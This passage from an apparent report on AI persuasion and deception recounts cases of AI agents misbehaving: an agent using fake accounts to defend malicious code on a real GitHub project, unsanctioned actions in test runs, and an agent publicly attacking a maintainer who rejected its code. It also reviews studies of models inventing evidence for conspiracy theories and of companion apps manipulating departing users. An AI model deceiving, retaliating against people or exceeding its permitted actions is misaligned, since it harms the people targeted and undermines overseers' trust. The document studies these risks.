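Demir said the two accounts gave detailed explanations of why he was wrong. The explanations looked like rational persuasion, but they defended a falsehood, and neither person offering them existed. If someone had told the maintainer that both accounts belonged to the code's author, Lena Brandt's support would have had no effect. Under the removal test, her endorsement therefore belongs with the lie, even though a real colleague's endorsement would have been ordinary persuasion.

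The attack on Shambaugh is harder to classify. Its factual errors may have been mistakes of the kind language models often make, rather than deliberate lies. It also wasn't a threat in Nozick's sense, because the agent did not first offer to stay silent if he accepted the code. The post was already public when he read it, and giving in would not have undone the damage. In the formula above, *p* and *q* were both 1, so the left side was zero and he had no reason to give in. He would have had a reason only if he expected the agent to delete the post in return, or to publish something worse if he refused.

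The post could still persuade other people that Shambaugh had been unfair, and their disapproval would put pressure on him. A maintainer who has read about the case may also hesitate before rejecting the next agent's code, even though no agent has threatened them. Soft influence on an audience can therefore put pressure on one person, much as a threat would.

### Why the targets held out

In the July case, the people involved could check the claim. Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about the code. The chatbot confirmed his suspicions, and he stood by his warning. AISI also mentions a member of the public who opened the code in an isolated environment to see what it did.

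The maintainer also had little to lose by saying no. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a useful repair would bring him 1 unit of benefit and harmful code would do him 100 units of harm. If he thinks the code is harmful with probability *m*, the expected value of accepting it is (1 − *m*) − 100*m*, which is positive only if *m* is below about 1%. Once Demir had raised the alarm, the agent had to remove almost all of the maintainer's doubt, and a story that was only more plausible than Demir's would not have been enough.

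Shambaugh had different advantages. He could point to an existing project rule instead of defending a personal preference. He also knew from the start that the author was a machine, so, he explains, he did not have to fear that an obsessive stranger might come after him physically. He had already removed his personal information from the online services that sell it, and he had time to write a reply the same day. He doubts that the next thousand people this happens to will be so well prepared.

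Demir found the harmful change partly by luck. He was not responsible for the project and noticed the change only because he wanted to improve his CV. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

These defences would have helped the organisations facing extortion much less. Checking the code exposed the agent's lie, but checking a ransom note would only have confirmed that the criminal had the files. The organisations also had much more to lose by refusing than the maintainer, who lost at most a minor repair.

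### What the cases cannot show about frequency

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs (21%). This figure does not apply to ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the usual filters and had sometimes made the task look impossible. The runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so one bad run could make others worse. Many of the actions did not involve pressuring anyone.

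Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began an attack on a real GitHub project in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Anthropic started these replays from a chosen point in the original transcript, when the model was already well on the way to the attack. The replays are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often a model gets to that point.

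In an earlier, larger investigation, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about, all of which took place during cybersecurity evaluations, and no others as severe. The search was not designed to find agents that put pressure on people.

Nobody has published a count of the AI agents in everyday use or of how often people turn them down. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Matplotlib's volunteers face a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code, and Shambaugh calls the attack on him the first of its kind. Together these suggest that retaliation was rare in February 2026. But OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun, had been out for only about two weeks, so there had been little time for other cases to appear.

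The known cases are also a skewed sample. Open-source projects hold their discussions in public, which leaves a record that private emails would not. Both maintainers refused. A maintainer who had believed Lena Brandt might never have learned that anything was wrong, and people who pay an extortionist often have reasons to keep quiet.

Even a victim who comes forward may not know they were dealing with an AI. Demir thought he had caught a human hacker, because the agent was "clearly lying to me" and he did not think an AI could do that to real developers. He learned otherwise only when AISI contacted him. Without AISI's records, anyone counting such incidents would have attributed this one to a human.

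## AI against expert human persuaders

When researchers had AI models and expert human persuaders argue for the same positions in 2026, the models changed their listeners' views more. This kind of comparison is a better way to measure persuasive ability than the GitHub and Matplotlib cases. We can learn little from those cases about how persuasive AI can be, because one agent was defending harmful code and the other was attacking the man it needed to convince.

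### Results up to 2025

Earlier contests were much closer. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

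When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant moved towards the opponent's side were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 26% to 161%. Without it, the odds were 22% higher, but the interval ran from −16% to 77%, so there was no clear difference between GPT-4 and a human.

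GPT-4 clearly beat people only when it had personal information, but the experiment does not establish that it won by using this information to tailor its arguments to each person. Testing that requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it, and Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues admitted in an *Author Correction* (2026) that they had miscalculated this comparison. The corrected figure is 49% higher odds with the information, with an interval from −3% to 128%, which includes no effect.

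The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, while its human opponents wrote more. This instruction seems more important now than it did then, because later results suggest that it took away a model's main advantage.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when a quiz taker picked the answer they were assigned to promote. The human persuaders were ordinary participants from an online research platform. Quiz takers picked the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a person.

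*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the two just described. On average, models and humans differed in persuasiveness by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, which is practically no difference. But results varied widely between studies, and the average combines very different tests. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the result describes an earlier generation of models.

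### The contest with experts

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at AISI, which funded the study. They preregistered all four experiments, filing their plans publicly before collecting any data.

The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, legalise physician-assisted suicide or raise the state pension age. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, averaged across three questions. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader who argued for that position, and rated it again. They were not told which kind of persuader they had.

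A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic instead. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, after adjusting for their initial ratings. If people who start at 40 finish at 41 after the neutral chat and at 54 after talking to a persuader, the persuader's effect is 13 points.

The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders. The first was 132 ordinary participants, who had no preparation and could earn a £10 bonus for performing in the top 10%. The second group came from a tournament in which 1,154 people competed in four rounds over three weeks. The researchers invited roughly the best tenth, and 87 took part.

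The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions they thought they could argue best, and every other group had to argue the same positions. They had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research each, and held about five practice conversations. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the topics a week in advance and earned £140 an hour.

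In each group except the ordinary participants, the most persuasive member won £1,000, and the next three won £750, £500 and £250. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus averaging about £8 for every conversation, based on how they did compared with the AI. The bonus gave even those with no hope of a top prize a reason to try.

The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. The researchers instructed them all to persuade mainly by providing information, which earlier work had found to be the most effective strategy.

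| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points (95% interval) | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, while the debaters moved them by about 8. Expertise helped the humans only slightly. The debaters did 3.6 points better than ordinary participants, which is less than the AI's lead over the debaters.

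Averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The researchers had adjusted each estimate towards the group average because each person had only a handful of conversations. Without that adjustment, three people appeared to beat the AI at the usual level of statistical significance, but about 16 would have done so by chance if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

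The AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position (8.7 points) than among those who already leaned towards it (3.7 points), probably in part because people who already agree have less room to move.

In text conversations with strangers, the models were clearly more persuasive than the debaters and canvassers they faced. It is less certain that they are more persuasive than the best human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited.

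### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap partly by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read the instructions it had been using, and see how much they had persuaded the other person in each of their earlier conversations. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have written there.

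After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and used more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI still led them by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7).

Slowing the AI down had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and were ready in under a second. The researchers then made some of the models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and limit it to about 51 words.

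The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset it every day. If *E* is the average length they were aiming for, *M* is a model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the conversations already completed, the next day's limit was

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose a model is halfway through and has averaged 60 words per message against a target of 51. Its new limit is (51 − 30) / 0.5, or 42 words, which brings the overall average back to 51 if the model complies. The slowed AI therefore matched the debaters' average message length, though individual messages could be longer or shorter.

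Under these limits, the AI and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI did 4.2 points worse than the same models without limits. This is good evidence that the models' lead depended on how much and how fast they could write, because the researchers assigned slow or fast AI at random and changed little else about the models. They limited speed and length together, so the result does not show how much each mattered.

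An AI system's speed is a real advantage outside an experiment, where nobody has to slow it down, but the experiment's rules may have exaggerated that advantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that no one could use AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send 300 words almost as quickly as a model, though they would still have to choose the right answers.

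### Whether facts explain the difference

Hackenburg and colleagues think that speed and length mattered because they let the AI include more information. An automated system counted the checkable claims in each conversation, and found about 37 from the unrestricted AI and 12 from the slowed AI. Groups of human or AI persuaders that made more claims were also more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups.

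The participants' ratings are consistent with this. When the AI was slowed, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 11.8 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points, and they found the AI more human.

The number of claims is probably only part of the explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that the debaters went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 but only tied with them. If persuasion depended only on the number of claims, the slowed AI should have won. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones or responded more closely to what the other person had said.

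The researchers also did not vary the number of claims on its own. A longer message has room to state more facts, explain them, answer objections and sound well informed. Any of these could contribute to the effect.

### How good the arguments were

The contest with the slowed AI is the best measure of argument quality, if quality means how persuasive a message is for its length. By that measure, the models were as good as coached debating champions and about twice as persuasive as ordinary participants.

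The experiments offer much less evidence about quality in the sense of soundness. Counting checkable claims does not establish whether they are true or relevant, or whether the conclusion follows from them. Accuracy varied widely between models. Participants thought the AI argued well, but less so when the same models had to be brief, which suggests that they were partly judging the amount of material. Outsiders cannot easily assess the arguments either, because the researchers have released only 24 example conversations. AISI does not allow the rest to be shared, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models.

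Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) reports that the psychologist Tom Stafford sees the role of facts as "good news for human reasonableness". He thinks that if an AI has to offer evidence to persuade people, what it can reasonably claim limits what it can persuade them of. He has a point, because the models' main method at least looked like rational persuasion, and it is sensible for people to change their minds more when they see more evidence.

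But persuasion is only rational if the target can check the reasons, and hardly anyone could check 37 claims in 14 minutes, which is one every 23 seconds. Hölbling and colleagues describe a well-known psychological theory that people either think through the arguments or rely on shortcuts, such as how credible the source seems. A long list of facts could work in both ways, by giving people good reasons or by making the persuader seem knowledgeable. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 against 5.4 points), which fits either explanation, because these people had more to learn and were also less able to spot a weak claim.

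### Raising money for charity

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked by text for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for this charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

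In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the AI raised donations by 17.2p per person compared with a neutral conversation, and that the canvassers raised them by 6.4p. The widely repeated claim that AI was nearly three times as effective comes from these figures. The revised version, from November, gives 21.3p and 6.6p, which makes the AI slightly more than three times as effective.

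The ratio is less certain than it sounds because, in the first version, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0p to 12.8p, and dividing by such an uncertain number can give almost any multiple. The difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is more certain, at 10.8p with an interval from 6.4p to 15.1p. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

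Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the researchers overstate this result, because the donations were "fractions of a pound" and people may behave differently when more is at stake. The objection is strong. On the revised figures, the AI would raise about £147 more than the canvassers per thousand conversations. The firm's actual donors had given an average of about £36 each of their own money, while the participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just received. The canvassers' usual skills may matter more in persuading someone to make a larger gift. Still, the AI and the canvassers asked for the same small sums, so the size of the donations does not explain why the AI raised more.

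The reason the AI outperformed the canvassers is also less clear in this study. The researchers told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but they did not test a slowed version. Their earlier work had also found that conversations with a lot of information were less effective at getting people to act. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques they were asked about, including emotional appeals, although the researchers had told it to use only one. That could mean the AI was good at all of them, or that people who had just decided to give remembered the whole conversation more favourably.

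### Limits of the experiments

The participants earned about £12 an hour to have these conversations. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that people who sign up for a study volunteer their attention, whereas a canvasser on a doorstep has to win it first. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had to do this in the study, which left out a part of the job that professional canvassers may be particularly good at. How much of the AI's effect would survive in ordinary life is a separate question.

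The contest also took place entirely in writing, between strangers. Canvassers who normally work face to face could not use their voice, their appearance or the slight awkwardness people feel when refusing someone in person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so the handicap may be small, but nobody has run the same contest in person. They also note that a friend or someone's own doctor may persuade them more easily than a stranger would, and the AI did not compete with either.

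The paper is still a preprint, as Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, so it may not have been peer reviewed. The November revision has a more modest and accurate title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

That version also adds a follow-up survey from September 2026, which the researchers had not preregistered. They surveyed participants typically ten months after the conversation in the first two experiments and about five months after in the others. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. When the researchers offered people another £1 to divide, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

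Most participants discussed each issue only once, but an AI system could return to the same subject many times. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would last or add up. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude became less persuasive as the questions went on, while the human persuaders did not. But both Claude and the humans promoted wrong answers about half the time, which gave the quiz takers good reason to become wary.

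## Persuasion with false claims, and where deception belongs

In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI did best when it could give people many factual claims. Specific, relevant claims can still be wrong, and the methods that make a model more persuasive tend to make more of its claims wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on this trade-off.

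### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The procedure and the measure of persuasion were much the same as in the expert contest, except that all the persuaders were AI models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers tested several ways of making the models more persuasive.

| Change | Average gain in points |
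|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The reward model is a form of post-training, which is training done after a model has learned to predict text. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference to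 how persuasive they were.

Post-training could matter more than size for how persuasive a model is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are equally large. They estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, whether the researchers put it in the model's instructions or used it in training. It included people's initial opinions, their reasons for holding them, and details such as age and party. The small gain fits the corrected result from the GPT-4 debates, where the benefit was too uncertain to rule out zero. These experiments did not test an assistant that has talked to someone for months, which would know much more about them.

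Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for models told to use facts and evidence. Two strategies that work for human campaigners, appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions the researchers tested.

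### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The model scored 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

The most persuasive models were less accurate when instructed to use facts. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and, in one experiment, from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5. The reward model also reduced the accuracy of the open-source models by 2.2 percentage points.

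The researchers then looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, its training and its instructions. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation overall contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. People in these 500 conversations therefore read about three times as many accurate claims as average (roughly 15 or 16 instead of five) and about seven times as many inaccurate ones (six or seven instead of one).

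It is less clear whether the false claims contributed to the persuasion. Telling one large model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger evidence is that, among versions that made the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. False claims seem to have persuaded people about as well as true ones, and to have become more common because the models were making more claims of every kind. David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing them (Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

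If that is right, a developer could make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive, at least on subjects with plenty of true material. The training on successful conversations supports this, since it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness about the same.

### Chatbots in three elections

In a Nature study also published in December 2025, Rand and other colleagues tested the same kind of persuasion on voters in three national elections. They randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Its instructions were to be respectful and factual, and the participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

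In the United States, 2,306 people took part in the experiment about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Chatbots that discussed policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of the advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections. Among 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

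News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about a third of the American effect remained after a month, which would be a little over one point for the likely Trump voters. It also reports that one in 25 American participants changed their voting intention after the conversation, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland. Shifts of this size could matter in a close election, but only if a campaign could get large numbers of opposing voters to talk to its chatbot. Waldron quotes Rand's warning that reaching those voters is "a high bar to clear".

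Facts were central to persuasion, as they were on British policy questions. When the researchers stopped a chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. This is better evidence that facts matter than a correlation between claims and persuasion, because it comes from an experiment.

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people agreed with this finding, so it does not rest only on the AI system that checked the facts. Co-author Gordon Pennycook compares it with earlier findings that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information, which suggests that the models may have learned the imbalance from what people write. Vargiu and Nai (2025) worry in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that such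 persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'", even when the models are told to be truthful.

In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate and had the smaller effect, so the extra inaccuracy had no obvious benefit. However, the two chatbots talked to different groups of voters, so this comparison can't show whether false claims make a chatbot more persuasive.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

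Conspiracy theories are a better test than political questions of whether truth has an advantage, because most conspiracy theories are false. Political questions may have good arguments on both sides and no correct answer.

*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand, found that conversations with a language model made people less confident in conspiracy theories. Jones and Bergen note that the researchers partly credited the model's knowledge of obscure versions of these theories and of counterarguments that an ordinary person would not know. In a later experiment, the arguments still worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect did not depend on respect for AI.

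The same ability can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They accepted only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale, and randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. A separate fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

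| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

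Most of the models could raise belief about as well as they could lower it. One participant's confidence that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

GPT-5.2 was the exception. When instructed to argue for the theory, it argued against it in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference on the older GPT-4o, which tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

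Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds. In about 15% of these conversations, it did not argue for the theory at all. When it did, it had 64% of the standard version's effect, so the freedom to invent evidence seems to have accounted for about a third of the original effect. This comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment because the groups were recruited separately.

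This seems to conflict with the political experiments, where inaccurate claims brought no extra benefit. A likely explanation is that a model can find plenty of true facts in favour of raising or lowering the state pension age, but fewer in favour of a false conspiracy theory. Lies would then help most when few true facts support the claim. Even so, more lying did not always persuade people more. Claude raised belief more than Gemini or Grok did, though a much smaller share of its claims were false.

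### Whether truth has an advantage

Participants were poor at recognising which side was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5). Their trust in AI also rose more after a conversation that promoted a theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that the arguments for the theories seemed more informative because they were more surprising. The model was also agreeing with something participants already half suspected, which people tend to find pleasant.

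In the first experiment, the average effects were similar, but large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

A larger difference appeared when the researchers asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. Among people who heard the case against the theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it, that share rose by only about 8 or 9 points with Claude and Grok, and neither increase was clearly different from zero. People may be more careful about what they say in public because being wrong could embarrass them. The participants never published their posts, so the experiment measured only what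 they said they would do.

False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the experiment, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, and belief in the theory fell below its original level. But everyone received this correction within minutes, from a system that had a transcript of the first conversation and the instructions behind it. Outside a laboratory, someone has to discover the deception and then get the deceived person to listen. True claims therefore have some advantage, but apparently little of it comes from people detecting falsehoods during a conversation.

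### Three ways to classify deception

People disagree about whether deception belongs with coercion, with persuasion, or in a category of its own.

The case for grouping deception with coercion is that both override the target's will. Whether the system lies to the member of the housing cooperative or threatens her, the contractor gets a vote that she would refuse to give if she were free and knew the facts. Many legal systems let people out of contracts obtained by fraud or threats for much the same reason. The two can also overlap, since a threat to publish messages the system does not have is also a lie.

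The corrections in the conspiracy experiments came close to applying the removal test to real people. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points after the model promoted the theory and fell by 19.2 points after the correction. When the model had argued against the theory, correcting its false claims left the change in belief intact, though the researchers tried this only in the fourth experiment. This is the pattern the test predicts, because the case against the theory did not depend on the false claims. But people who had heard the case for a theory ended up 5.8 points below where they started. Removing the lie alone should have returned them to their starting point, so the correction probably also persuaded them that the theory was wrong.

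El-Sayed and colleagues, like Jones and Bergen, instead place deception within persuasion, as a type of manipulation. Their best argument is that a lie works the same way as an honest argument, by changing what someone believes. The experiments support them, because lies and honest arguments changed beliefs by similar amounts and often appeared in the same conversation. If someone has read 15 true claims and seven false ones, it may be impossible to tell which of them changed her mind. Defences such as checking the evidence or hearing the other side also work against both lies and honest arguments, but neither would stop a blackmailer who really has the messages.

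El-Sayed and colleagues also argue that people can in theory resist persuasion but not the "irresistible incentives" of coercion. This argument is weaker, because the member resisted the threat when she gave it a probability of only 0.4, but she could hardly resist a lie that she had no reason to suspect and no way to check.

The remaining option is to treat deception as neither coercion nor persuasion. Jones and Bergen note that some authors, including Susser and colleagues, use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, which makes manipulation, including deception, a separate category. The argument for this is that a deceived person is in a different position from someone who has been threatened or honestly persuaded. A member who gives in to a threat knows she is acting under pressure, so she can ask for help or try to reverse the vote later. A member who believes a lie thinks the decision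 is her own and may defend it to the rest of the cooperative. But she will think so only until she learns the truth, unlike a member who has seen genuine quotes.

The removal test cannot settle the dispute by itself. It groups bribes with threats and lies, yet few people would call an ordinary bribe coercion. The test identifies choices that depend on something the influencer has added, but we need other reasons to explain why adding it is wrong.

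Deception seems to fit best in its own category, because it works like persuasion but leads the target to make a choice she would not have made if she had known the truth. If there are only two categories, soft and hard, deception belongs with hard influence, because the line between them depends on whether people act against their will. Researchers who measure persuasion still have good reason to study lies and honest arguments together, since a model can use both in the same message.

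### Lies, careless falsehoods and selective facts

The removal test treats an honest mistake the same as a lie. Suppose the system misreads a rival's quote and sincerely reports, if a machine can be sincere, that the contractor is cheaper. The member votes yes, but would vote no if someone corrected the error. Her vote is based on a false claim, although nobody has deceived her.

One can separate lies from mistakes by checking whether the falsehoods depend on the system's instructions or rewards, as Jones and Bergen's definition of strategic deception requires. GPT-4o's conspiracy arguments meet this condition. When the researchers withdrew permission to invent evidence and told the model to be truthful, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The model could evidently have avoided most of the falsehoods, and produced them because its instructions allowed it to. The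 remaining false claims look more like mistakes, as do those of the election chatbots, which had instructions to be factual.

The reward model in the British experiments is a borderline case. Nobody designed it to favour falsehoods, but it selected the replies most likely to change people's minds, and more of the claims in those replies were false. It resembles a salesman who never plans to lie but repeats whatever sells without checking whether it is true. A developer who knows that this kind of training makes a model less accurate, and uses it anyway, is responsible for more than an innocent mistake.

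Selective facts cause the opposite problem, because they can mislead people and still pass the test. For example, the system showed the member two genuine quotes and left out a cheaper one. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression. They think it explains why GPT-4o could still promote conspiracy theories after they told it to be truthful. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. However, the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, so those conversations may have differed in other ways. Some also still contained false claims.

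Paltering counts as deception if deception means deliberately causing a false belief, because a true statement can cause one. The removal test can cover paltering if it corrects the false belief as well as any false statement. The two quotes have led the member to believe that no rival is cheaper. If someone tells her about the third quote and she goes back to voting no, the selective evidence fails the test, as a lie would.

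This version should not count every omission against a persuader. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Knowing about the allergy would have changed the decision, but a persuader who did not know about it has not deceived anyone. The omission is deceptive only if the persuader knew about the allergy and left it out to create the false belief. Researchers could look for this in a language model by asking the same model to argue the other side. If it readily produces the missing fact, it had the information available, though that does not prove it left the fact out to mislead.

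The amended test also requires someone to know which beliefs are false. This is easy with a missing quote and usually possible with a conspiracy theory. It is much harder with questions like whether Britain should keep the monarchy, where a model can give one person a list of true points in favour and another person a list of true points against. Each might change their mind after seeing the other list, even if neither has a false belief to correct.

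## Influence through emotion, and where manipulation begins

An AI system can also influence people by making them feel guilty, curious, frightened or fond of it, without telling them anything, true or false, about their options. Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, are an obvious place to look for this. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras, so they benefit when people keep talking.

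### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation. In three collections of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell such as "goodbye" or "gtg", and the share was over half among some of the longest conversations. An app that recognises a farewell can try to persuade the user to stay.

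The researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion, and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the replies. They found no manipulation in the replies from Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing. Across the other five apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz.

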